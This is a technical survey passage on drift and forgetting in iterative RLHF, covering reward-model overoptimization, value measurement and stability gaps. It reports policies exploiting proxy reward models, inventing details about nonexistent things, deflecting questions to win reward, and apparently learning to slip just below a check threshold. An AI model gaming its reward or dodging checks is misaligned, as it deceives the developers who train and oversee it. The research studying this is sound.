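Distance from the human data also doesn't show whether a change in expressed values is desirable, since the data can have biases worth correcting. Raters may come mostly from one country or political group, and they may reward answers that agree with the person asking. If a later round uses a broader group of raters, a move away from the first group's opinions could be what the developers wanted, but it could just as well come from bias in the reward model.

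Models could also be judged by how well their values represent people's, and current models seem to fall far short. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, compared 106 models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. Most models were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other. Of 21 representative models, 11 also varied less in their answers than the population of any country. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to training that deliberately makes models stable and controllable. This may suit a developer who wants a consistent assistant, but not one who wants the model to reflect the range of human opinion.

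Liu and colleagues treat equal agreement with both groups as the goal. This is reasonable for many political questions, but a model can have an agreement score of 0.5 without being neutral if it takes the Democratic side on half of the questions and the Republican side on the other half.

Developers can turn the standard they set before a run into a target for each topic, such as at least 80 percent of answers neutral on abortion and at least 95 percent opposed to racism. They can then plot the distance to each target, and drift counts as a problem only if that distance grows.

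### What classifiers and surveys miss

Bhatia and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify stances, and it seems fairly reliable. Two of them checked 100 answers and agreed with its labels on 92 percent. On 25,000 answers, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned the same label 93 percent of the time, although two language models may well make the same mistakes.

Classifier errors matter most when they change during training. If a policy learns to write longer answers, more of them will be cut off at the 256-token limit before they reach a conclusion, and the classifier may label them neutral. The curve would then show a drift towards neutrality caused by the change in length. To check for this, people can label a sample of full-length answers from both checkpoints without knowing which checkpoint wrote them.

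The neutral label also covers both refusals and balanced discussions, which made up 62 percent and 38 percent of a sample of 500 neutral examples from WildChat. A model that switched from refusing to explaining both sides would therefore show no drift, even though users would notice the change.

Multiple-choice surveys need no classifier, but they have a more serious weakness. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, the relationship between the training mixture and the measured preference also reversed in most cases. The models had apparently learned to favour certain option numbers as well as certain opinions. Replacing the numbers with letters also weakened the measured effect, especially after DPO or GRPO. Ordinary instruction-tuned models were similarly unreliable, and about half of the time the answer they chose with the options reversed differed from the one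 they gave under other versions of the prompt. A team that uses survey questions should therefore average over several option orders and use the same prompts at every checkpoint.

Single answers are too noisy for either method. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to predict the emoji in a tweet, five times per tweet and at a low temperature of 0.2. For more than half of the tweets, the five answers were not all the same. This result supports comparing distributions of answers, although predicting emojis is very different from judging the death penalty.

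Both methods also measure only what a model writes when someone asks for its opinion. Liu and colleagues tested their models on three social bias benchmarks, and the scores did not consistently follow the opinions in the training data. A model's answers about immigration policy may therefore be a poor predictor of how it would treat an immigrant's job application, so a team would have to test that separately.

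## When the reward model is exploited: evidence from repeated rounds of RLHF

A policy can move away from its human data because its reward model gives high scores to bad responses. Researchers call the learned reward model's score the proxy reward, and quality by the intended standard the gold reward. Measuring gold reward properly would take human judgements at every checkpoint, which few teams can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost by using a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They used its labels on pairs of responses to train smaller reward models, then trained a policy against those smaller models. The large model could then score the policy at every checkpoint.

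### Why the proxy becomes less accurate

Part of the gap between the two rewards is plain noise. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions. Selecting responses with high proxy scores also selects lucky errors, and the share of the proxy gain that is real is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

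If the variance of the gold reward is three times that of the proxy's error, three quarters of any gain in proxy reward is a gain in gold reward. This kind of noise slows improvement but never makes the gold reward fall.

The gold reward falls only if the reward model's errors get worse as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model whose training pairs always favoured the longer answer. It learns to reward length, and the policy then produces answers longer than any in those pairs, past the point where more text helps. They attribute most of the decline in their experiments to failures of this type, which occur outside the reward model's training data.

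Reward models trained on people's labels lose accuracy too. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a Meta chat model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In each period, annotators ranked new responses, and the team retrained its 70-billion-parameter reward model on all the labels collected so far. The table gives each reward model's accuracy, in percent, on four batches of human-labelled pairs from late 2024.

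| Trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

The September reward model had lost most of its skill a month later. On live conversations between annotators and the chat model, its accuracy on later batches was between 50.0 and 51.3 percent, where guessing would score 50. The policy's drift can't explain all of the decline, because the prompts came from newer user traffic and the product was also changing.

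### The rise and fall of gold reward

In the reinforcement-learning runs of Gao and colleagues, which used PPO without a KL penalty, the gold reward followed a simple curve:

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, in standard deviations. The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast the policy improves at first, and $\beta$ (which is not the strength of a KL penalty here) sets how fast exploitation eats into the improvement. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak:

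$$\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\qquad R(d^*)=\beta\,d^*$$

With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.2$, the gain peaks at 1.48 when $d^*=e^2\approx7.4$, a KL divergence of about 55 nats. The gain is 1.39 at both 25 and 100 nats, 0.99 at 200, and zero at about 400. The proxy reward rises throughout, roughly in proportion to $d$.

The peak is broad, so overshooting it slightly loses little reward. But its position is sensitive to $\beta$. If $\beta$ is 0.25 instead of 0.2, the peak moves from 55 nats to 16, so a KL limit from one run is a poor guide to the next. Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$. Policy size hardly mattered, and the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, because it changed how far the policy moved from its starting point but not the gold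 reward at a given KL. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

The curve has also fit later results reasonably well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to DPO and related methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold reward. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL. Correcting the objective for length did not remove the overoptimization.

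Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the peak gold reward depends on $M$, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold reward grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$. Under that formula, about half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons occurs by 10,000. A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well, so the steeply diminishing returns are a safer conclusion than the exact formula. The experiments selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model and did not train a policy. All the comparisons also came from that model, whereas iterative training collects labels on samples from the latest policy.

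### Four rounds with a new reward model each time

Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict what fresh labels would be worth. If a policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the total gain is

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\Big)=R(d)+\beta\,d\log k$$

In the example, covering the 100 nats in four rounds would raise the gain from 1.39 to 4.17. This estimate is optimistic because it relies on the untested assumptions that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances can be added together.

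Wolf and colleagues ran the experiment with much smaller models. The policy had 410 million parameters, the proxy reward models had 70 million (160 million in some runs), and a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model replaced human labellers. In each of four rounds, the gold model labelled the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions, and a new proxy was trained on the labels. The policy was then trained against that proxy for 6,000 steps of PPO with a very weak KL penalty. Nearly every configuration was run with eight random seeds.

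In the first round, the gold reward dropped below zero beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at such distances when the policy restarted from the supervised model each time. The gap between proxy and gold rewards narrowed from round to round, but the gains also shrank and began to level off after three rounds. Some overoptimization remained in every configuration. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of the two rewards on the same scale and found that they moved apart again at high KL in every round, so the averages alone had made the later reward models look better than they were.

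The experiment varied what each round inherits from the earlier ones:

| Inherited part | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest round only, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or everything pooled | Pooling was best, especially between 50 and 200 nats |
| Reward model | The latest, the mean or minimum of all the scores, or one model with averaged weights | Little difference at 70 million parameters; at 160 million, the mean and minimum came close to pooling the data |
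| Starting policy | The previous round's policy, an interpolation, or the supervised model | The supervised model was the most robust |

Pooling probably worked best mainly because it gave the reward model more data. The fixed-size sample also contained pairs from every round, yet it did only slightly better than the latest pairs alone. But with pooling, training the reward model takes more compute each round.

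#### Recovering from a bad round

Policies carried over from an overoptimized round did not recover. They overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Runs that handled the preference data the same way but restarted from the supervised model improved every time. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of entropy, which left PPO little to select from and may also have given the next reward model uninformative pairs.

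Interpolation is a compromise between carrying on and starting again. It moves the weights part of the way back to where the last round began:

$$\theta_k^{\text{start}}=(1-\eta)\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{start}}+\eta\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{end}}$$

With $\eta=0.5$, each new round keeps half of the last round's change. This gave steady improvement on average, and more with the larger reward model, but the most strongly overoptimized seeds did not recover. A team usually has one run, not eight, so the method is unreliable for recovering from overoptimization.

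Restarting from the supervised model avoids the problem because it discards the damaged weights, while the progress survives in the preference data and the better reward model. But the policy has to relearn everything in each round, which limits how far it can get. This limit may be less severe than it sounds, since Meta's team also began every cycle with supervised fine-tuning of the same Llama 3.1 checkpoint, partly on highly scored responses from its recent models. Seven of the eight versions it released after launch raised engagement.

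Carrying a policy over can also work. Dong and colleagues got good results by continuing from the latest policy in every round of DPO, as did Ackermann and colleagues through several reference resets. The difference may be that Wolf and colleagues trained every round for the full 6,000 steps, although the gold reward had peaked long before that in the first round. In their interpolation runs, they also measured the KL penalty from each round's new starting point, so the penalty did little to keep the policy near the supervised model. These results suggest that a team can build on a round if it stopped in time, and should otherwise go back to an earlier checkpoint.

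#### When retraining reinforces the error

New labels do not always repair the reward model. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, point out that the policy determines what the next reward model learns from, while ordinary training ignores this influence. Their analysis shows that a policy which did account for it would avoid responses that the reward model overrates. They add the missing term to the training score, in simplified form:

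$$r_\phi(y)-\gamma\,\big(r_\phi(y)-U(y)\big)\,\lVert\nabla_\phi r_\phi(y)\rVert^2$$

Here $r_\phi$ is the reward model with weights $\phi$, $U$ is the true quality, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. The penalty is largest for overrated responses whose scores are highly sensitive to the reward model's weights. In practice $U$ is unknown, so a second version estimates the overrating from how the reward model's scores changed when it was last retrained. A response whose score dropped was probably overrated.

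In a ten-dimensional toy problem, ordinary iterative training approached the best answer and then drifted away from it. This drift was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true quality, and a larger reward model helped considerably. The toy reward model learned from only the 50 most recent examples, while Wolf and colleagues got their best results by keeping all the examples. This difference makes the two results, which seem to conflict, easier to reconcile.

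The evidence from language models is more limited. The experiment used a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy and a 9-billion-parameter Qwen judge on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering. The version of the correction with access to the true preferences beat ordinary training in 63 percent of decided comparisons. The practical version won 55 percent, with nearly half of all comparisons tied. These results show that the correction helps, but not that ordinary retraining made the policy worse than when it started.

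### Better judges than a simulated gold standard

A simulated gold standard, like any model used as a judge, may share the proxy's biases. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that labels can differ from what people really want, which no simulation of this kind can detect. The models in the experiment by Wolf and colleagues are also much smaller than those used in practice today. A 70-million-parameter proxy is easy to exploit, so the experiment is better evidence about which choices help than about how much overoptimization to expect.

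Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, used stronger checks. They averaged two 8-billion-parameter gold models from different families and compared the result with judges from a third, which agreed with it on about 86 percent of pairs. Policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters trained for 600 steps with a KL penalty. The measure of exploitation was the share of the proxy gain without a matching gold gain:

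$$1-\frac{\text{gold gain}}{\text{proxy gain}}$$

By the end of training, this share was between 41 and 66 percent. In one run it rose from 7 percent at step 50 to 39 percent at step 600. Even so, the gold reward levelled off and fell at most 0.1 standard deviations from its peak, probably because the penalty limited how much the policy could change.

The policies kept changing even while the average gold score was flat. Wang, Du and colleagues asked them 300 ordinary factual questions and another 300 about invented studies, laws, towns and other things. The table gives the percentage of each kind of answer.

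| Policy | Reward model | Factual questions: correct | Factual questions: no answer | Nonexistent things: invented details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (before training) | 41 | 10 | 83 |
| Qwen | Qwen | 35 | 10 | 97 |
| Qwen | Llama | 21 | 67 | 17 |
| Llama | None (before training) | 35 | 21 | 95 |
| Llama | Qwen | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| Llama | Llama | 2 | 98 | 30 |

Neither reward model reliably scored true answers above false ones. The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident detail, and its policies made things up even more often than before. Policies trained with the Llama reward model, which rewarded signs of diligence, explained how to look an answer up instead of giving it. The policy in the last row had learned to deflect questions, so its drop in accuracy from 35 percent to 2 would look like severe forgetting on a benchmark but is little evidence of whether the knowledge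 is gone. Average gold reward did not reveal the problem because the prompts used to measure it came from a general instruction dataset, where such questions are rare.

Simple style checks would also have missed much of the exploitation. Formatting, stock phrases and similar habits explained 6 to 30 percent of the unsupported gain, and length was associated with 14 to 30 percent, with some overlap between the two.

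Nie and colleagues provide the evidence from real users. Before launch, annotators compared each new version with the previous one and preferred the new one 50.2 to 52.5 percent of the time, while the reward model scored it higher 53.6 to 57.6 percent of the time. The reward model therefore overstated the progress, though it was right about the direction until version 12. It scored that version higher in 70.7 percent of comparisons on user prompts, above the usual 50 to 65, but in a week-long randomized test active users engaged 2.9 percent less.

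The reward model's scores had in fact contained a warning sign, because version 12's win rate was only 43.7 percent on prompts from internal testers. The team now treats a win rate above 65 percent, or a large difference between the two sets of prompts, as a sign of overfitting. The threshold rests largely on one failure, so it isn't a reliable number for other teams to copy. The team also measured success by engagement, and a model that keeps people talking does not necessarily give them better answers.

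### Separating exploitation from exploration

Early in a round, exploitation looks like productive exploration. In both, the reward and the KL divergence rise, and agreement with the old human pairs may fall. A single run can pass from exploration to exploitation without any of these curves changing direction. In the worked example, the gold reward was 1.39 at both 25 and 100 nats, but further training would have raised it at 25 nats and lowered it at 100.

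The size of the policy gradient may give an early warning of reward exploitation. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths with a language model as the judge. The gradient grew sharply just as the policy began to exploit the judge and the policy's true accuracy collapsed. Penalizing large gradients prevented the collapse. But their theory covers only narrow peaks in the proxy reward, so a policy could still settle on a broad region of wrong answers while its gradient stays small.

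As in the A/B/C example, separating the two cases requires fresh judgements of the current outputs by the intended standard. Raters compare responses from the current checkpoint with responses from an earlier one, without knowing which is which. With 400 comparisons, the standard error is about 2.5 points, so a true win rate of 55 percent would usually stand out from an even split. If the reward has risen but raters don't prefer the new responses, the extra reward probably comes from exploitation.

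The same raters can compare pairs of responses that both come from the current checkpoint, which measures how accurate the reward model still is on that checkpoint's outputs. A policy may have improved even though its reward model's accuracy has dropped close to chance, as Meta's did on newer conversations. In that case the round was worthwhile, but the team needs a new reward model before it continues.

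It seems best to check outputs chosen at random. Wang, Du and colleagues tested this by checking some training samples, which meant replacing the proxy reward with the gold reward and adding a penalty if the proxy had greatly overrated the sample. With the expected penalty held constant, checking 20 percent of samples with a mild penalty gave a win rate about 4 points higher than checking 2 percent with a severe one. Random checks worked as well, per check, as checks aimed at suspicious samples. Under the targeted rule, slightly more samples than expected fell just below the threshold for a check, which may be an early sign that the policy was learning to avoid checks.

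## Temporary drops that reverse as training continues

Some drops in a policy's performance reverse with further training, so stopping the run is not always the right response, even when raters confirm the drop. The best-known example comes from continual learning, where researchers train one network on a series of tasks. Performance on the old tasks drops sharply when a new task begins and then partly recovers, a pattern called the stability gap.

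De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, found temporary drops by testing image classifiers after every training step instead of only at the end of each task. They mainly tested networks that replayed stored examples from old tasks. In a sequence of 20 tasks, average accuracy at the end was 32.9 percent, but the lowest accuracy each old task reached during training averaged 0.5 percent. A team that evaluates its policy once per round could miss a drop like this, or measure at the bottom and mistake it for a lasting loss.

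The depth of the drop was also a poor predictor of how much accuracy was lost by the end of training. In another experiment, each new task used the same images of handwritten digits, rotated further. Increasing the rotation from 10 to 80 degrees per task lowered the average low point in accuracy by 25.1 percentage points, from 94.3 to 69.2 percent, but lowered final accuracy by only 6.6 points.

De Lange and colleagues explain the pattern by splitting the gradient into two competing parts, with a weight $w$ that sets the balance:

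$$\nabla L = w\,\nabla L_{\text{new}}+(1-w)\,\nabla L_{\text{old}}$$

When a new task begins, the network already fits the stored examples, so the gradient of their loss, $\nabla L_{\text{old}}$, is close to zero and the first updates optimize only for the new task. As performance on the old examples falls, this gradient grows and the network relearns them. A penalty on the KL divergence from the earlier model also fails to constrain the first update, because its gradient is exactly zero while the two models are identical. In RLHF, this happens again whenever a team resets the reference to the current policy.

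Performance on old tasks can drop temporarily even when training includes all the old data. Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, trained a network on five image tasks in sequence, adding each new task's data to all the earlier data. Accuracy on the first task still dropped severely whenever a new task began. They argue that the path the optimizer takes causes these drops. Weights that do well on every task exist, but gradient descent passes through weights that do badly on the old tasks before reaching them.

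### V-shaped curves in language models

Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap*, saw a similar curve when they trained the 3-billion-parameter OpenLlama on 50 billion tokens of medical web text. Accuracy on medical questions fell over the first 5 billion tokens, even though the model steadily improved at predicting medical text. Accuracy then rose above its starting level. Scores on common-sense questions also dipped and then rose.

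The researchers propose that answering a medical question takes both medical knowledge and a general ability to follow instructions, and that early training builds the first at the expense of the second. The evidence is indirect, mainly the common-sense scores and the finding that weights initially changed proportionally more in the model's lower layers than in its upper ones. The competing-gradients account also fits less well here, because the main runs replayed no old data that could restore the lost ability. However, the researchers had filtered the medical text from a general web corpus, so training on it probably still exercised many general skills. Mixing in data that resembled the original pretraining corpus improved scores early in training, which fits this reading.

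Supervised fine-tuning can produce the same drop and recovery. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained several pretrained models on about 20,000 worked maths solutions. After one epoch, Qwen3-14B was much better at maths but worse at following instructions. After eight epochs, its instruction-following score was 68.9 percent, above its initial 64.2 percent. A team that stopped after the first epoch would have concluded that maths training damages instruction-following.

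Longer training did not always help. Qwen3-14B's instruction-following score was only 52.8 percent after the same eight epochs with lower-quality solutions. When Ren and colleagues kept the learning rate constant and trained for 16 epochs, some scores dipped, recovered and then fell again. The models also became more willing to answer harmful requests even as their reasoning improved, so a rebound in one ability is not evidence of a rebound in another.

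In these runs, responses were longest when performance was weakest and became shorter as performance recovered. Response length is a less useful sign of recovery in preference training, where it can also rise because the ranker favours long answers.

### How facts can return without replay

*When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, October 2026) showed that old facts can return even when the training data contain nothing related to them, and explained why. The researchers first taught a small transformer the invented biographies of 4,000 people in two equal groups, A and B. Each biography gave six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. Each group used a different half of the possible answers for each attribute, so a city that appeared in group A never appeared in group B. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose answers all came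 from B's half.

In a transformer with the usual feedforward layers, recall of group A fell from near-perfect to 53 percent by step 30, recovered to 93 percent, and then gradually declined to 73 percent by step 1,200. Recall of group B barely changed during the first drop.

In a version without feedforward layers, recall of A fell further, to 12 percent. The model still ranked the correct answer first among the answers in A's half for 86 percent of the facts. It could tell A's facts apart, but it scored answers from B's half above the correct ones.

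#### The common shift

To find the mechanism, Palit and colleagues built a much simpler two-layer model that shows the same three phases. Each fact pairs a key, which represents the question, with an answer. The keys share some structure:

$$k_i=\sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

Here $\mu$ is common to all facts, like the wording "The hometown of ... is", and $e_i$ is specific to fact $i$, like a name. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much the keys have in common. The first layer turns a key into a hidden state $h_i$, a normalization step rescales it to a fixed length, and the second layer converts it into probabilities for the answers.

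Training on a new fact also moves the hidden states of old facts, in proportion to how much their keys overlap. The overlap between any two keys is about $\alpha$, so the hidden state of an old fact $a$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dh_a}{dt}\approx-\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average error gradient of the new facts. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on which old fact it is, so all the old hidden states move together. Because every new answer lies in B's half, the errors agree on one thing, which is to make that half more probable. The common shift therefore pushes the answers to A's questions towards B's half, but it leaves the differences between A's facts mostly intact.

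If the new answers come from both halves, most of this push cancels out and there is no collapse.

#### Why the shift reverses

The recovery depends on the normalization step. Since the rescaled state has a fixed length, a larger common shift leaves less room for the part that identifies each fact. Let $s$ be the size of the shift, $\sigma$ the size of the fact-specific part, and $d$ the number of dimensions of the hidden state. On the simplifying assumption that $s$ and $\sigma$ are the same for all new facts,

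$$\frac{ds}{dt}=\alpha\sqrt d\;\frac{\sigma\,(\sigma\,\gamma_{\text{shared}}-s\,\gamma_{\text{ind}})}{(s^2+\sigma^2)^{3/2}}$$

The shared margin $\gamma_{\text{shared}}$ measures how strongly the common direction favours the correct new answers over the model's current predictions. The individual margin $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ measures the same for the fact-specific parts. The shift grows while it helps the model predict the new facts and shrinks once it hinders those predictions.

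At first, the fact-specific parts of the new facts point to wrong answers, so $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ is negative. Shrinking those parts reduces the error, so the shift grows. Once the model has learned the individual facts, $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ is positive, and a large shift obscures correct information. By then the common direction can do little more to reduce the error, because it only narrows the answers to the correct half. For example, with $\sigma=1$ and $s=2$, margins of 0.5 (shared) and −1 (individual) make the bracket in the numerator 2.5, and the shift grows. With margins of 0.1 and 1, the bracket is −1.9 and the shift shrinks. The old facts share the shift, so they become readable again as it shrinks.

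The collapse comes first because the model learns shared structure faster than individual facts. With $n$ new facts, each fact's own error affects its hidden state with a weight of $1/n$, while the part shared by all the errors has a weight of $\alpha$. In the simulations, $\alpha$ was 0.5 and $n$ was 128, so the shared part had 64 times the weight.

Without normalization, the equation reduces to $ds/dt=\alpha\,\gamma_{\text{shared}}$. Nothing then pulls the shift back, and in the simulations the old facts never recovered.

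Even with normalization, the recovery is incomplete. The model's remaining errors on the new facts drive the reversal of the shift, so the reversal weakens as those errors disappear. Training also moves each old fact slightly in its own direction. These individual changes are small during the collapse, but nothing reverses them, and they accumulate into the slow erosion.

### Removing the shift from trained models

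Palit and colleagues tested the explanation on the transformers themselves. They calculated the average change in the model's output scores for the facts in group A since the start of fine-tuning, then subtracted it from those scores. In the transformer with feedforward layers, this raised recall at the bottom of the collapse from 53 to 99 percent. In both transformers, it removed the collapse and left only the slow decline.

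They also changed the data, giving the new people answers from both halves. Recall of the old facts then declined slowly and steadily instead of collapsing and recovering. But with feedforward layers, it was still 94 percent after 1,000 steps, about 20 points higher than group A's recall after its recovery.

The last test used OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model with about 1 billion parameters, and 422 real-world facts. The model recalled 87 percent of these facts at the start. The researchers fine-tuned it in separate runs on invented people with random attributes and on little-known real products with their manufacturers. At each checkpoint, they removed the largest single direction (the top singular component) from the change to every weight matrix in the transformer blocks, then measured recall. The table gives the results in percent.

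| New facts | Step | Old facts, as trained | Old facts, direction removed | New facts, as trained | New facts, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28 | 77 | 3 | 1 |
| Invented people | 400 | 38 | 70 | 90 | 40 |
| Real products | 80 | 73 | 88 | 46 | 25 |
| Real products | 400 | 55 | 79 | 100 | 66 |

Removing a random direction of the same size made no difference. Removing the top direction lowered recall of the new facts, but it did more than undo training. In the products run, the edited model recalled 79 percent of the old facts and 66 percent of the new ones. When the model reached the same 66 percent on new facts during ordinary training, it recalled only 72 percent of the old ones.

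Without the edit, the old facts partly returned in the run on invented people but kept declining in the run on products. Palit and colleagues think this is because a product's type hints at its maker, as a car model suggests a carmaker, so the common direction stays useful and training never removes it. If so, shared structure that helps a model generalize to new facts can also keep old ones hidden. They acknowledge that the two kinds of facts differ in other ways and that they tested only one pretrained model.

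### Reading a dip and a rebound

These experiments suggest that a single recall curve can combine three processes. The collapse comes from what the new data have in common, the reversal from learning the individual examples, and the erosion from small changes to each old fact.

Because the causes differ, a deep dip does not mean that much knowledge is gone. In the transformer with feedforward layers, halving the learning rate made the collapse shallow. Avoiding the dip also does not protect the old facts in the long run. When Palit and colleagues blocked the common shift throughout training in the simple model, recall never collapsed, but after 5,000 steps it was 45 percent, compared with 51 percent in the run that had collapsed and recovered.

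A partial rebound is just as ambiguous, because lasting loss continues during it. Replay reduces the temporary dip much more than the lasting loss. In the simple model, replaying 16 of the 128 old facts raised the lowest recall of the facts that were never replayed from 17 to 50 percent, but raised their final recall only from 54 to 62 percent. A team that judged replay by the size of the dip would greatly overestimate how much lasting loss it had prevented.

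This work does not establish a fixed waiting time either. Changing the learning rate and batch size moved the bottom of the collapse from step 34 to step 100 in the transformer without feedforward layers. Progress on the new facts was a better guide. With 500 new people, recall of those facts was 36 to 44 percent at every low point, but with 125 people it was 89 percent. If the model has already mastered the new data and the old ability has not started to return, more of the same training seems unlikely to bring it back, because the errors that drive the recovery are gone.

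Small rises need the same caution. In the first 30 steps, OLMo's recall of old facts rose from 87 to about 93 percent, although it was not retrained on any of them. Fine-tuning had made answers in general more likely than other continuations, and the model had already ranked the newly correct answers first among the possible answers.

All of this evidence comes from supervised training, and none of it tested preferences, values or chat quality. The common-shift experiments concern only the recall of facts. If the mechanism carries over, preference training may resemble the products run more than the run on invented people. A ranker that consistently favours detailed answers gives the chosen responses a common feature that stays useful throughout training, so training may never remove the shift. On-policy training adds another obstacle to recovery, because a policy cannot relearn an answer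 it has stopped sampling, as happened with the letter puzzles in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*.

### Dips and rebounds in preference training

Published preference-training runs show many declines but hardly any rebounds. The most direct evidence is from *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026), which trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on a fixed set of summary pairs. The model's win rate against its starting version was 51.8 percent after one epoch, 45.0 percent after two and 34.7 percent after four. The researchers did not test within epochs, so they could have missed a brief dip and recovery, but the overall decline is far larger than the margin of error.

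They also followed each chosen response separately. Of those that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.6 percent lost more in every later epoch. For a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model trained on UltraFeedback, the figure was only 35.6 percent. Most of these responses therefore stopped losing probability at some point, but the paper does not report whether the model's outputs improved when they did.

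Results with SquaredPO, a second loss function in the same paper by Pipano and colleagues, suggest that the decline was avoidable. SquaredPO strengthens the penalty on a chosen response as its probability falls, which pushes the probability back up. On the summary pairs, only 10.9 percent of the responses that lost probability in the first epoch lost more in the second. Yet the win rate stayed at about 51 percent throughout, so the rebound in log-probability did not make the summaries better.

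In other offline runs, the win rate also peaked before training ended. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), DPO's win rate peaked early in the first of two epochs and never exceeded that peak, while response length and KL divergence kept rising. A version with a length penalty improved steadily. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) reports a DPO win rate that peaked and then fell while accuracy on held-out human pairs kept rising. It also reports a GRPO run on the same dataset that did not decline. The log-probability of the chosen responses can also rise and then fall, the opposite of a temporary drop. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* describes DPO runs where this happened because of the squeezing effect.

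Iterative runs are closer to a team's actual situation, but most are too short to show whether a drop reverses. In *TPMM-DPO* (2026), the length-corrected win rate of ordinary iterative DPO fell from 28.7 percent in the second round to 23.4 percent in the third. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) also found a drop in the third round, which it tentatively attributes to reusing the same prompts. Both experiments ended after that round. The four-round experiment by Wolf and colleagues continued after a bad round, and its overoptimized policies did not recover.

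Changing the training seems more likely to help than waiting for a drop to reverse. *TPMM-DPO* used an average of earlier models as the reference and got a third-round win rate of 31.6 percent. Using learned weights for the average raised the win rate to 38.8 percent.

Two reinforcement-learning runs did show reversals, but in other quantities. *ReCode* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model to use updated programming interfaces, with rewards that a program could check. The reward fell for the first few hundred steps and then rose. The paper suggests that the model was starting to explore, but does not test this. The drop was also in the new task rather than an old ability. In *DR Tulu* (2025), which trained a research assistant against evolving scoring rubrics, response length and the number of tool calls fell, rose and fell again. The paper speculates that the model first dropped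 unsuccessful habits from supervised training. However, length and tool use do not measure quality, and the last decline may reflect the limits that training placed on both.

The clearest recovery during preference training happened between stages. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), supervised fine-tuning lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's average benchmark score by 20.5 points, and the following DPO stage recovered 10.2. The paper attributes this recovery to a repaired reasoning format, not to regained knowledge. A larger model in the same project gained 15.9 points on MMLU, while its other scores barely improved or fell slightly. The share of its answers cut off by the length limit fell from 24.9 to 12.5 percent across the benchmarks, so much of the apparent loss of knowledge was probably due to unfinished answers.

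## Testing whether a lost behaviour is still stored in the model

Cut-off answers are only one reason why a model can fail at something it has not really lost. It may also have stopped using an ability that training left largely intact. A team can look for such an ability with three tests on a saved copy of the checkpoint, without affecting the run itself:

| Test | What a positive result shows | What a negative result shows |
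|---|---|---|
| Change the prompt | The model can still produce the behaviour, unless the new prompt taught it | These prompts do not bring the behaviour out, though others might |
| Retrain briefly on a few old examples, then test on others | Something useful remains, if the behaviour returns faster than in a model that never had it | Nothing remains that speeds up relearning, or the model first has to unlearn a strong new habit |
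| Probe the internal representations | The information is present in a readable form, though the model may not use it | This probe can't read the information at the layers tested |

A common probe is a small linear classifier trained to predict the missing information from hidden states, the vectors the model computes between layers.

All three tests can give false positives. Worked examples in a prompt can teach the model a behaviour it had not stored, and so can retraining. A classifier can learn to solve the task itself. The best safeguard is to run the same test on a comparable model that never had the behaviour.

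### A task that seemed to vanish in 150 steps

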